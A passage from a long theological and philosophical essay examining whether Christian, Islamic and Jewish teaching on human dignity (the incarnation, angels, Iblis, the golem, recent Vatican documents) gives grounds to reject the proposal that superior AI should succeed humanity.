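It is a weaker answer to Wessling's point about newborn babies, who would lack the worth that Ballard describes if God had never become incarnate. Ballard comes close to this point when he asks whether potential is already valuable, as people may admire a young pianist for what she could become. He says that philosophers disagree, but that if potential is valuable, people have two sources of worth, and the incarnation amplifies the worth they already had. Secular thinkers could not appeal to this potential, because it is the potential to be made incapable of evil by God and healed of whatever prevents a fully human life. The woman without language has this potential too, and she will be able to take part in the life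 of heaven.

The incarnation and the potential for glory fit together well as sources of dignity, but the incarnation then explains less. If a baby's potential for glory is enough to make killing her wrong, she would have her rights without the incarnation. If it is not enough, babies in a world without the incarnation would lack those rights. Ballard can accept the first option, since he mainly wants to show that Christianity explains dignity better than secular theories can. That option is more awkward for an opponent of AI succession, because a God who can heal a woman who has never spoken could presumably also glorify a conscious machine. The potential for glory therefore does not exclude the artificial agent, and the incarnation excludes it only if God's choice of human nature sets humans apart from everything else.

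### Why God took human nature and not another

Aquinas thought that God's power left other options open. In the *Summa Theologiae*, under the heading *Whether one Divine Person can assume two human natures*, he argued that a power that can do one thing and no more is limited to that thing, and that no created thing can limit God's. The Son could therefore take on a second human nature, rather as a man can wear two garments. Aquinas was not asking about other species here, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the second nature being human. It would seem to allow God to take on the nature of a dolphin, or of a machine, if machines have natures in the relevant sense. (Feser, who regards a computer as a collection of parts with assigned functions, would probably say they do not.)

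In *Whether human nature was more assumable by the Son of God*, Aquinas set two conditions for a nature to be fitting for God to assume. It must have a certain dignity, meaning that it can know and love God, and it must need restoring. Animals lack this dignity. Angels have it, but the good ones need no restoring and the fallen ones, in his view, are beyond repair. Only human nature meets both conditions. Aquinas held that God could still assume another nature, just as God could cure a disease that we call incurable because it has no ordinary cure.

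The condition of need weakens the successionist's case. Shiller wants to build minds without human failings, and he counts the lack of those failings as a reason to prefer them. On Aquinas's account, a flawless mind would be no more suitable for an incarnation than an unfallen angel. God passed over creatures that were naturally superior to humans and chose humans partly because they were damaged. Anyone who accepts this account has no reason to think that humans' many defects count against the honour of the incarnation.

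A flawed machine is a harder case. It would not inherit original sin, since it does not descend from Adam. But if it understood right and wrong, had learned cruelty from the people who trained it, and could repent, it would appear to have both the dignity and the need. Aquinas would deny that any machine could understand in this sense, but that returns the argument to the nature of the intellect, where the natural law argument also ended.

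### Lessons from extraterrestrials

Theologians have worked through much the same problem in thinking about life on other planets. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, addressed it in his 1958 essay "Will We Lose God in Outer Space?", later collected in *The World's Last Night and Other Essays* (Lewis 1960). He was answering the complaint that it would be absurdly arrogant for one race among a million to believe that God had come down for it in particular. According to 1517's *What CS Lewis Thought About Aliens*, he thought people would first have to know, among other things, whether there are animals elsewhere, whether any have rational souls, whether those have fallen as humans have, and whether God has denied them redemption through Christ.

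Lewis also considered the possibility that God redeems other species through what he did on Earth. In a passage quoted by Christianity Today (2023), he wrote that this would give humanity a "pivotal position" but would not imply that humans are superior or that God favours them. He thought humans treat strangers badly, writing that "Man destroys or enslaves every species he can."

This argument defends Christians against the charge of speciesism by giving up much of what an opponent of AI succession wants. If humanity's position does not imply that God favours humans, it is hard to see why it should justify anyone else in favouring them. Similarly, the woman whose pen Lincoln borrowed played a pivotal part in history, but she cannot expect a larger share of the nation's resources than other people.

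Andrew Davison, now Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford, thinks God may have become incarnate more than once. Theologians largely rejected this idea until the twentieth century, according to Davison (2023) in *Multiple Incarnations*, and some still do. Nesteruk and Soldatov (2019) argue against it from Orthodox theology and modern cosmology in *Christian theology, extraterrestrial intelligence and a hypothesis of multiple incarnations*. Davison asks whether further incarnations would be suitable, rather than whether they are necessary. He thinks they might be, because God is more generous than he needs to be and because it would be fitting for each kind of creature to be able to turn to a person rather than a foreign idea. In reply to people who fear that aliens would lower human standing, he asks why humans should be worth any less if other creatures share the basis of their worth (quoted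 in *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, Thomistica's review of the book in which he argues for this view).

If Davison is right, the incarnation does not in principle exclude other creatures, and God could honour machines by taking on their nature too. Engineers might give an agent intelligence, emotion or a body that can suffer, but it would still be up to God whether to take on its nature. For now, Christians believe in an incarnation only in human nature, and they have no comparable reason to believe in one among machines. This answers Shiller's first assumption better than any list of human abilities, because a designer cannot copy something God did.

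Aquinas thought that there could be only one kind of rational animal. Davison also suggests reading this to mean that all rational animals would be fundamentally the same kind of thing, even if they belonged to different biological species and their bodies realised reason in different ways. One could then say that Christ took on the nature of a rational animal, which a rational alien would share. An organism that engineers had assembled from living cells might share it too, if it could reason. Whether the incarnation honours only humans therefore depends on how broadly one describes what God became.

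### Clough's objection

David Clough, a theologian who writes about animals, thinks the best general description of the incarnation is that "God became a creature". In *On Thinking Theologically about Animals* (2014), he points out that Jesus was male as well as human. Christians do not infer that God saves only men or prefers them to women. Clough thinks it is equally mistaken to infer that God privileges the human species, and he accuses theologians of using Christ to prop up their "species self-importance". John's Gospel gives some support for a broad description, since it states that the Word became "flesh". In *The Word Became Flesh* (2015), Alexis-Baker argues that "flesh" connects the incarnation to all animals, although he also insists that it matters that Jesus was a Jewish man.

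In *God, Christ, and Animals* (2014), the theologian David Fergusson finds it hard to believe that the species God became was incidental. He asks whether God could have saved the world by becoming a crocodile. People would not have known about it, it would have had no connection with the history of Israel, and it is hard to imagine what would have replaced the crucifixion. Clough agrees that a crocodile Christ is absurd, but says it would be equally absurd for Jesus to have lived alone on a remote island, or among the earliest humans, before there was language to record what he said. Yet nobody concludes from this that God has a special regard for first-century Palestine.

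Clough's comparison with maleness is not quite fair. The bishops at Chalcedon taught that Christ has a human nature but did not teach that he has a male one. If Gregory's rule applied to sex, women would remain unhealed. Christians therefore already had a reason other than vanity about their species to treat humanity as more basic than maleness. If Ballard is right that human sin called for a sinless human life, being human was also essential to what Christ did in a way that being male was not.

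But this explains why God became human without showing that he ranks humans above other creatures, just as a doctor can visit the sickest family in a village without ranking them above their neighbours. Clough is right about that, and Lewis had said much the same. The incarnation can give humans a worth that does not depend on their abilities, but it cannot easily give them a higher place than everything else. If Clough is also right that God became a creature in the sense that matters, the honour extends to animals such as hedgehogs, and perhaps to the artificial agent, which humans would have made out of things God created.

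### Contempt and disappearance

Whatever its scope, the honour is a reason not to despise human beings. The Dominican Walter Farrell makes this point in *A Companion to the Summa, Volume IV*. If anyone could justly have looked down on people, it was God, who had an infinite distance to stoop, but Christ "was never contemptuous". A Christian could say this to anyone who describes humanity as a rough draft for something better. The honour would also be a reason not to torture or enslave people, or kill them on the grounds that they were holding the universe back.

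It is less clear that the honour requires people to exist. If the young people in Ballard's village moved away and the last old farmer died, nobody would have insulted the captain. Lincoln's pen suggests a stronger obligation, because a museum curator who threw it out on the grounds that ballpoints write better would have misunderstood why it was there. The same criticism fairly applies to someone who wants to replace humans because machines would do better. But a museum needs only one such pen, and Shiller was willing to keep a token number of humans.

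In his letter, Gregory also condemned anyone who taught that Christ had since given up his flesh, and insisted that Christ still has his body and will return with it. If so, human nature cannot become obsolete, because God has kept it. But for the same reason, it would still exist if humans on Earth died out, so a Christian cannot argue that people must keep having children to preserve the nature God honoured.

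The best argument from the incarnation against the voluntary decline Shiller favors is about motive. He wants human beings to die out because better designs are available, though he does not sneer at them. People who ended their species for that reason would be treating the nature God chose for himself as a poor design, and a Christian could reasonably call that contempt. The objection would not apply if the population declined because couples wanted smaller families.

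The argument may be stronger against people who want to turn themselves into something else, as in the version of succession where AI-augmented humans take over. If augmentation changed their nature, and Gregory's rule is strict, they would be leaving the nature that Christ healed for one that he had not. Davison notes that humanity might end through "self-adaptation" into another species. He says some such endings raise significant questions about Christ and salvation, but he leaves those questions open. Aquinas, however, wrote that Christ's grace would be enough for many worlds, if they existed, so it might also reach beings with a different nature.

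The incarnation also gives Christians a model of how to hold power. Ballard writes that Christ showed that a proper lord of creation is willing to die for those in his charge. This fits the idea that humans hold an office they may not simply hand over to machines. A religious successionist could use the same example to argue that humanity should die out for its successors. But Christ died for people who already existed and needed saving. The beings Shiller wants to make room for do not exist yet, so humanity does not have to die out to rescue them.

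## Angels, the golem and artificial successors in religious thought

Jews, Christians and Muslims have long believed that humans share creation with angels, who are more intelligent and knowledgeable than people, never grow old, and mostly behave better. If a superior mind were entitled to take humanity's place, angels would have had that right long before computers existed. Religious writers have therefore had centuries to consider what humans are worth if they are not the most intelligent creatures. Some also considered what people would owe to a mind that people had made.

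### Angels

Aquinas argues in his *Summa Theologiae* that angels are, "absolutely speaking", more in the image of God than humans are, because the image consists chiefly in having an intellect and angels have better ones (*Question 93. The end or term of the production of man*, New Advent translation). Humans resemble God more closely only in secondary ways. A human being comes from another human being, as God the Son comes from the Father, and the soul is present in every part of the body, as God is present throughout the world. He adds that these likenesses count only in a creature that already has an intellect, since otherwise animals would be in God's image too.

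He also answers an objection that an intellectual nature cannot come in degrees. All the members of a species have its nature equally, he says, but one species can have a more perfect nature than another. This ranks a genius and the woman without language equally, which agrees with Lee and George's view. But it would also rank a species with better minds above humanity, including one that engineers might one day build.

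Angels' higher rank does not entitle them to what humans have. The Letter to the Hebrews, in the New Testament, quotes the psalm in which God makes humans a little lower than the angels. But it also says that God did not put the world to come under the angels' control (2:5), and that Christ came to help Abraham's descendants and not angels (2:16). It describes angels, though they have greater minds than humans, as spirits whom God sends to serve the people he is saving (1:14).

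Aquinas also gave a reason for God to make lesser creatures at all. In an early work he wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but a universe containing both is better than one containing only angels. A Christian who agrees has a reason besides Adams's to doubt that a good maker must always make the best creatures possible. But this repeats the objection from diversity, which Shiller's token number of humans would satisfy.

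The devil is a simpler counterexample. Christians traditionally regard him as a fallen angel far more intelligent than any human, but they do not conclude that he should therefore rule.

These beliefs apply only partly to machines. Angels don't need land or electricity, so theologians who ranked them above humans never had to consider the competition for resources on which Shiller's argument depends. Aquinas also held that the good angels can no longer turn bad, and nobody can promise that a good AI will stay good.

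Christian tradition also allows for better minds looking after people, since many Christians believe in guardian angels. A successionist could argue that a benevolent AI overseer would be much the same. But Aquinas thought that angels can persuade people but cannot move their wills directly, so people still make their own choices. A guardian angel also answers to God, who appointed it, whereas an AI overseer would answer to its makers or to nobody.

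Angels also differ from AI in that they understand what they know. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, follows Aquinas in comparing humans with animals and angels, and adds AI to the comparison. He treats smartness and understanding as separate dimensions, and thinks AI has rapidly become smarter but still understands nothing. Some of his evidence is out of date. When he told a chatbot in 2020 that he had lost control over his fingers, it suggested that he look for them on a hand, a mistake that current models would rarely make. The distinction, which Lee and George also draw, doesn't depend on such mistakes. But Haselager also accepts that scientists may eventually explain understanding and build it into a machine, which would then be more like an angel than he thinks AI is now.

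### Iblis and Adam

The Qur'an describes a quarrel over whether humans deserve their position. God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a deputy or steward, on the earth. They ask why he would choose a creature that will spread corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him. He replies that he knows what they do not. He then teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels cannot supply, and orders them to bow to him (2:30–34). Iblis, the Satan of the Qur'an, refuses. In Muhammad Asad's translation, quoted in Alim's *Surah 7. Al-A'raf, Ayah 12*, Iblis says "I am better than he" because God made him from fire and Adam from clay.

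The angels' question resembles Shiller's complaint that evolution left humans cruel, and God does not deny the angels' charge. Iblis goes further and ranks himself above Adam. The early Muslim scholars Hasan al-Basri and Ibn Sirin said that Iblis was the first to reason by comparison.

Some commentators answered Iblis by arguing that clay is the better material, since clay is calm and things grow in it, while fire burns. This reply is risky because it accepts his practice of ranking beings by their material. If humans hold their place because clay is better than fire, they should give it up to anything made of a better material than clay. It seems better to say that Iblis would have been wrong to refuse even if he was right about fire, because God had honoured Adam and a comparison of materials could not cancel that honour.

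A Muslim could say the same to someone who thinks that a better design entitles machines to replace people. But successionists do not usually rank minds by their material. Someone who says that a machine could never matter because it is made of silicon and not flesh may reason most like Iblis. The story is therefore a warning against contempt for machines as well as for people.

The Qur'an seems to give Adam his position partly because he knew more than the angels. *Answering Divine Love* (2023) points out that premodern Sunni commentators explained human distinctiveness by knowledge and stewardship, and argues that an artificial superintelligence would take away both. It proposes instead, inspired by the Sufi thinker Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1240), that God loves to be recognised and that humans are distinctive in how fully they can respond. In this account, they respond by imitating divine virtues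 that look illogical, and by showing fragility and lack instead of superiority.

This is close to Dorobantu's argument about vulnerability, and it has the same weakness. *Answering Divine Love* allows that a superintelligence already responds to God's love in part. It says only that the superintelligence would need to improve considerably to respond as well as humans do, and engineers might achieve that.

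The Muslim theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, who died in 1210, would have questioned whether fragility is a mark of distinction. Most theologians of the Sunni Ash'ari school held that prophets and righteous people outrank angels, partly because humans have to struggle against their desires to obey God. Al-Razi came to disagree. He observed that a baker works hard for necessities that a king enjoys without effort, and nobody thinks this makes the baker superior. He also limited Adam's stewardship to the earth, which he considered a tiny part of creation. He noted that in Qur'an 17:70 God honours the children of Adam and prefers them to "much of" what he created, not to all of it. Writers on extraterrestrial life still disagree about the verse. Muzaffar Iqbal thinks it leaves room for creatures that surpass humans, while Hamza Karamali thinks no creature surpasses them.

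Al-Razi wanted to lower humanity's rank, but his view makes its stewardship of the earth more secure. If humans are stewards even though higher beings exist, their stewardship never depended on their being the best. When God chose Adam, the angels already existed and, by their own account, behaved better. The arrival of another capable being, such as an AI, would then be no reason for humans to give up the role.

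*Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, from the journal of Diyanet, Turkey's religious affairs directorate, offers a different reading of the verse, in which humans are superior to most creatures because of their intelligence and will. That reading would exclude the woman without language and might include an artificial agent. But in the verse God honours the children of Adam, and she is one of them regardless of her abilities.

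Stewardship also carries responsibility, which Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz (2025) hope to reclaim for the digital era in *Al-Istikhlāf framework in the age of artificial intelligence*. The Qur'an describes a trust that the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused to carry and that human beings took on (33:72). This supports the same objection to a handover as the biblical idea of stewardship. Whether a machine could ever be a trustee depends partly on whether it could really cause its own acts. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) addresses this question by drawing on the Mu'tazilites, a school of early Islamic theologians who held that people really cause their own acts and so can justly be held responsible for them.

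A Muslim successionist can cite one good text, Qur'an 35:16, which warns people that God could, if he willed, do away with them and bring "a new creation". God therefore does not owe people their continued existence. But the verse says that God has the power to replace them, and it does not invite humans to arrange the replacement themselves.

### The golem and the prayer quorum

The Talmud contains a short story about an artificial man. In the text in Sefaria's *The Golem*, the Babylonian sage Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Rabbi Zeira concludes that the man comes from the sages and tells him, "Return to your dust" (Sanhedrin 65b). The next lines describe two rabbis who studied the *Book of Creation* every Friday, made a calf, and ate it. Later Jews called such an artificial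 man a golem.

The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* notes that some modern readers have found a defence of very ambitious technology in the tradition. The story gives them some support, since Rava is a great sage and nobody rebukes him, but its ending offers little encouragement.

Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718), known as Hakham Tzvi, had a personal interest in the subject because people said that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made a golem. Jewish law requires a quorum of ten, called a *minyan*, for certain prayers. Ashkenazi, in *Chakham Tzvi 93*, asked whether a golem could be the tenth. His reasoning runs:

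1. God says that he will be sanctified "within the children of Israel", which seems to leave a golem out.
2. But the Talmud says that anyone who brings up an orphan counts as the child's parent. The Bible credits Michal with five sons whom her sister Merav bore, because Michal raised them. If the handiwork of righteous people is their offspring in a similar way, a rabbi's golem might be a child of Israel.
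3. Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man. Even if this was not murder, he would not have destroyed something that could have been useful as a tenth.
4. So a golem does not count.

He set aside the comparison with adoption because of what Rabbi Zeira had done, without refuting it, so a present-day Jew who regards AIs as humanity's children could try to revive it. In his third step, he considers only the golem's usefulness, which would be a strange way to decide whether it was a person.

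Ashkenazi explained separately why destroying the golem was not murder. In Genesis 9:6, the verse against shedding human blood, a Hebrew phrase usually translated as "by a human" can also mean "in a human". He took the verse to protect only someone who had formed inside another human being, as a fetus does, so it did not protect Rava's man. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* quotes a modern summary that extends the ruling to "any other artificial life form".

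Requiring birth from a woman excludes every machine, however intelligent, and includes the woman without language. But this criterion does not explain why a womb should matter so much, and it is hard to apply to some humans. According to Genesis, neither Adam nor Eve was born. *Religion and the Robot*, an article in the Orthodox journal Tradition, answers that every human descends from Adam, whose status came from his special creation. A child who developed entirely in an artificial womb would be a harder case. The Jewish bioethicists John Loike and Moshe Tendler would count her as human because her cells came from humans. That is surely right, but it replaces birth with biological descent, which is what the charge of speciesism was about.

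Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, also concluded that a golem could not count toward the quorum, but for a different reason. Bais HaVaad reports that he thought this obvious because of what a golem was unable to do. His reasoning leaves open whether a golem that could do more would count.

### Artificial persons

In *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, Navon (2025) distinguishes being human, which requires a human body and a human soul, from being a person, which requires only the soul. He equates the soul with what philosophers call human-level consciousness. He therefore accepts that an artificial mind with this consciousness would be a person of another species.

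Navon reads Rabbi Zeira as testing for a soul by conversation, much as Turing later proposed to test for thought. The man's silence alone could not have justified destroying him, because killing a person who cannot speak is murder. Navon suggests that Rabbi Zeira could somehow detect whether the man had the potential for speech, or that he already knew where the man came from. In the second case, his words were a spell that would have done nothing to a real human being. Current AI systems would have answered Rabbi Zeira fluently, and Navon agrees that conversation no longer proves anything.

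Jewish authorities disagreed about whether an artificial body could have a soul. Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century mystic, did not believe that anyone could bring a soul down into such a body. Meir Abulafia, who died in 1244, thought that God would supply the soul if the maker was perfectly righteous. Turing similarly suggested to religious critics that people who built thinking machines would only be providing homes for souls that God created, but he did not require the builders to be righteous.

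Navon regards Ashkenazi's requirement of a human mother as an anomaly. He cites Rabbi J. David Bleich's conjecture that authorities who excluded artificial beings meant only those without reason, and would have accepted one with a human soul. Bleich may be right, but in his argument about Genesis, Ashkenazi mentions the womb and not the mind. The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025) complains that Jewish discussion of AI often begins and ends with the golem, even though a golem is a body made by mystical means and an AI is code. The complaint is fair, because a few lines about a silent man are a weak basis for deciding what people owe to talking machines.

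For doubtful cases, Navon applies the rule that Jews should choose the stricter course when they might be breaking a biblical law. Under this rule, if there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, people must treat it as a full person, because otherwise they might be committing murder. The rule works well when the only question is whether to switch the machine off. It is less helpful when electricity is short and a hospital needs it, because keeping the machine running may then kill people whose personhood is not in doubt. Navon recognises this danger and warns that crediting mindless machines with personhood could lead people to sacrifice humans for them.

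Muslims are having a similar debate. Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* explains that in the Qur'an, God gives life to Adam's body by blowing into it from his *ruh*, or spirit. Doko (2026), in *From Combination to Individuation*, argues that it would be too quick to conclude that a machine can never be anyone because it has received no such breath. He draws on Ibn al-Arabi and on the seventeenth-century Persian philosopher Mulla Sadra, for whom nothing in creation is entirely dead and existence and awareness come in degrees. On this view, it is harder to explain how scattered awareness could gather into a single subject than how a machine could contain any awareness.

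According to Doko, such a subject's states would have to belong together instead of passing between separate modules, and it would have to be present to itself, not merely describe itself. It would also need a boundary between itself and the world, a continuous history, some drive to maintain itself, and a readiness to receive awareness from God. He thinks today's language models probably fail because they respond to one prompt after another without a lasting centre. An agent that runs for weeks with its own memory might come closer. He admits that many Muslims would reject his starting point because they read the Qur'an's statements about all things praising God as metaphor.

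Doko rejects the charge that building a mind is playing God, because engineers could only make the vessel and God would have to supply the mind. He worries instead that people might make a conscious being and design it to obey. He thinks moral concern for a machine should increase with its awareness. This is sensible for a machine that is barely aware, but it could be dangerous for highly aware ones. A machine more unified and more aware than any human might then deserve more concern than any human. Doko does not draw this conclusion, and avoiding it would require a principle like Lee and George's, that everyone above the threshold counts equally.

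Navon and Doko would both add new persons to the world if such persons turned out to be possible, but neither argues for replacing humanity. With enough new persons, humans could still become a small minority, and neither writer says who should then be in charge.

### Religious writers who welcome what comes next

Some Christians look forward to artificial believers. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor in Florida, argued in 2015 that Christ's redemption is not limited to human beings, and that Christians should encourage an autonomous AI to take part in it. AIs would then join human believers in the church rather than replace them.

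Benek helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. The association's members affirm that technology, together with following Christ, can help people become more fully human. They see scientific discovery as an expression of the image of God, and healing and improving the bodies of existing people as part of God's renewal of creation.

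The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, can appeal to a more unusual theology. Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement, taught that God was once as humans are now and that humans can become like him. For someone who believes this, human nature was always meant for a superhuman future. Latter-day Saint scripture also describes spirit as a fine kind of matter, and intelligence as something that was not and cannot be created. A Mormon may therefore find a spirit in a machine easier to imagine than Aquinas would have, though engineers would at most be giving that spirit a body.

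Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, has built an argument for God from this hope. It starts from trust that humanity will not die out before it becomes superhuman. If superhumans would probably create many worlds like this one, then this world probably has superhuman creators. Cannon also argues that such creators would probably be compassionate, and so could deserve the name of God. The reasoning resembles the argument that people probably live in a computer simulation, and it is no stronger than its guesses about what superhumans would do. But someone who accepts it has to hope that humanity survives the coming centuries, and could not be content for something unrelated to humanity to take over.

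Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, thought that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness. He held that human thought had spread around the planet in a layer he called the noosphere, and he counted early electronic computers among the things connecting it. He believed that the noosphere would eventually converge on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

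Teilhard's vision can sound like Sutton's four stages of the universe, but it differs in what happens to people. He held that true union makes the parties more distinct, as lovers become more themselves together, so the Omega Point would have to gather up persons without absorbing or discarding them. He expected human history on earth to end with humanity passing into God. If humans died out first and machines reached the Omega Point instead, much of what he hoped for would be missing.

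Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, extends Teilhard's ideas to AI in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020). She treats *Homo sapiens* as a stage of evolution, not its goal. She criticises transhumanists for wanting to upgrade and preserve separate individuals, and hopes that people and machines will grow together into a more deeply connected form of life. Her view is closer to succession than anything in Benek, because the result may no longer be human in the sense that Gregory of Nazianzus or Aquinas meant. Delio would answer that humans will have become this new form of life rather than been replaced by it. That answer works if people living now, or their descendants, take part in the change, but not if engineers build the new life separately and the old kind dwindles.

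The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called human beings God's "created co-creators". In *The Human Factor* (1993), he said that their purpose is to act freely to bring about the future most wholesome for the nature that produced them. They are "created" because they depend on God and on an evolutionary past they did not choose, but as "co-creators" they have a calling that includes technology, rather than one that technology rebels against.

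Hefner's definition could cover the making of artificial minds, and he was willing to see technology as a place where people meet God. But the definition doesn't clearly protect humanity's future. If machines would look after the rest of nature better, the future most wholesome for nature might contain few humans or none. Humans are part of nature too, so it seems right that a future without them would not be wholesome for all of it, but this argument gives humans no more weight than any other species.

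The clearest religious case for a handover came from outside these traditions. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to prepare for an AI so much more intelligent than humans that he thought people would call it a god. He told Wired magazine in 2017 that he wanted a peaceful transfer of control of the planet, reasoning that humans are in charge now because they are smarter than other animals. Jews, Christians and Muslims would object first to the worship. Their beliefs about angels also give them a reply to his reasoning, since none of the three religions teaches that humans have ever ruled the earth because they were the smartest creatures in existence.

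### Grace and technique

Many Christians object that all these projects look for fulfilment in the wrong place, because people reach their final happiness by grace, God's free gift, and not by technique. The Vatican makes the same objection to posthumanism. Aquinas argued in the *Summa* that no one can attain the vision of God by natural powers, and that only God can give it to people, not a higher creature such as an angel. By this reasoning, a superintelligence might cure diseases and end poverty, but it could not give people the vision of God, which Aquinas thought they needed most.

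*Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* asks whether the highest good is intelligence or love. It considers an imaginary future whose inhabitants are "autopotent", meaning they understand themselves completely and can put themselves into any inner state they choose. They could feel serene or devout at will, but friendship with God, like any friendship, depends on the other party. A drug can make a man feel loved without anyone loving him. Autopotent people would also still have to decide which states to choose, and a more intelligent person does not necessarily choose better.

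Religious transhumanists answer that God usually works through means, so technique does not compete with grace. Christians thank God for recovery through surgery without seeing the surgeon as his rival. Jesus healed the sick, and the Letter of James calls faith without works dead. Mormon transhumanists add that God ordained science and technology as means to the exaltation he promises. If a pill or an implant made it easier for a man to control his temper, he could receive that as a gift from God too.

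This is a good answer to anyone who objects to technology as such. Aquinas would presumably accept it for health and even for some virtues, but deny that any amount of preparation obliges God to give the rest. The disagreement is about what the means can achieve, and some Mormon transhumanists think they could achieve even the resurrection.

The answer gives much less support to replacing human beings. Surgery helps the patient who has it, but replacing her with a healthier woman would not treat her, whoever supplied the means. People who believe that God will perfect human beings by grace, and people who expect God to do it partly through technology, both hope that those same human beings will be there at the end.

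Like Adams's account of God's love, however, the appeal to grace doesn't exclude machines. A Christian could therefore accept an artificial person as a fellow recipient of grace and still refuse to let humanity die out to make room for it.

Religious enthusiasm for technology can be very different from support for succession. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox philosopher who died in 1903, thought that humanity's common task was to use science to bring its ancestors back to life. He objected to theories of progress in which each generation pushes aside the one before it. He would have had the same complaint about Shiller's plan, because a world of contented artificial minds would do nothing for the dead.

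## The Vatican's argument from Antiqua et Nova to Magnifica Humanitas

Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Catholic Church published three documents that apply its teaching on human worth to AI. They combine arguments from the image of God, natural law, God's love and the incarnation. The later two reject outright the replacement of humanity.

The three documents do not have equal authority. *Antiqua et Nova* is a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote it mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops. Pope Francis approved it in January 2025. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") followed in March 2026. The Commission approved it unanimously and Francis's successor, Leo XIV, authorized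 its publication, but the Commission only gives advice. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) has the most authority because it is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. The Church expects Catholics to accept what a pope teaches in an encyclical, although not every sentence in one is a matter of faith.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The main argument of *Antiqua et Nova* runs:

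1. When researchers call a machine intelligent, they mean that it behaves in ways people would call intelligent in a human. John McCarthy defined the field like this in 1955, and Turing's test follows the same principle. This is a functional sense of the word, since it concerns what a system produces and not how it does so.
2. Human intelligence is a power of the whole person. It includes step-by-step reasoning, but also what Aquinas called *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, without which reasoning could not start.
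3. People exercise this intelligence through their bodies and with one another, and it draws them towards truth and finally towards God.
4. AI has no body, no personal history and no openness to truth or goodness. It can imitate some of what human minds produce, but its abilities are "only a fraction" of theirs.
5. So AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

The Vatican's examples of human intelligence include an artisan who sees a shape others miss in raw material, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. People also learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and the Vatican denies that a device working only with data could match such experiences.

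Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, thinks this distinction is a good reply to materialism. Writing in Commonweal, he calls it an article of faith that the mind comes solely from the physical workings of the brain, and another that computers might become conscious if they ran enough operations. Filipović, a Catholic ethicist in Vienna, also praises the Vatican's account of human beings in a commentary titled *Antiqua et nova*, but thinks it separates them too sharply from technology. He argues that people have always needed tools to find things out, so nobody seeks the truth independently of technology. He is right about that, but it doesn't undermine the argument, because a tool can help someone see without seeing anything itself, as a telescope does for an astronomer.

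The Vatican worries about equating the two kinds of intelligence partly because of how people would then treat one another. If intelligence is just the ability to complete tasks, people may start to value each other by the tasks they can complete, and the woman without language would count for very little. The Vatican replies that a person's worth comes from being created in God's image, not from skill or success. An unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old man all have that worth in full.

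The Vatican is less clear about whether it is describing today's machines or all possible ones. In the main text it compares human intelligence with "current AI systems" and writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". But a footnote considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Even if such a system appeared truly intelligent, the Vatican writes, it "would still remain functional in nature". A machine's performance could disprove the claim about moral discernment but not the claim in the footnote, because the Vatican classes every possible performance as merely functional. Ross's proof that thought is immaterial also can't be refuted by anything a machine does, but Ross gave an argument for this, and the footnote gives none.

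*Antiqua et Nova* discusses succession only briefly. It notes that some people fear superintelligence could "eclipse the human person" and that others welcome the prospect. It responds, again in a footnote, that the enthusiasts see the body as an obstacle and not as part of who a person is. This criticism fits people who hope to upload their minds to computers, but it only partly fits Shiller. He complains about bodies that evolution shaped for survival, yet the successors he has in mind could also have bodies, as long as these were better than ours.

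### What makes dignity infinite

The account of dignity behind all three documents comes from the Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that Francis also approved. It distinguishes four senses of the word. Moral dignity depends on how a person behaves, so a torturer can lose it. Social dignity depends on the conditions she lives in, so poverty can take it away. Existential dignity depends on how she experiences her own life, and illness or addiction can damage it. Ontological dignity belongs to every human being because God willed, created and loved her, and nobody can lose it. Leo repeats the distinction in his encyclical and calls the idea that people must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious".

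The Vatican calls this dignity a gift from God, but also says that it is intrinsic and not conferred by others. A gift comes from outside, but both claims can be true if God gives people dignity by making them human, rather than by honouring them afterwards as Wolterstorff's monarch honours his friends. This account avoids Redmond's objection that an honour does not raise anyone's worth as a person. It also avoids Wessling's question about babies whom God might have chosen not to love, because nobody could be human and lack the gift. But it ties worth to human nature, so God's love no longer explains that worth separately.

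John Paul II called human dignity infinite when he was speaking to people with disabilities. Leo uses the word because God's love, which calls people to friendship with him, is infinite, and because that love is unconditional, so people could search forever without finding anything that could cancel it.

Neither reason makes dignity an infinite quantity. If it were one, one human being would be worth as much as eight billion, because adding infinities together gives nothing larger, and Shiller's token number of humans would preserve all the worth there was. It makes more sense to treat infinite dignity as a limit on what anyone may do to a person, one that holds in every circumstance and that no amount of some other good can justify crossing. Killing one woman to create a thousand blissful machines would then be wrong, and so would killing her to create a million. But this limit doesn't determine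 how many people there should be.

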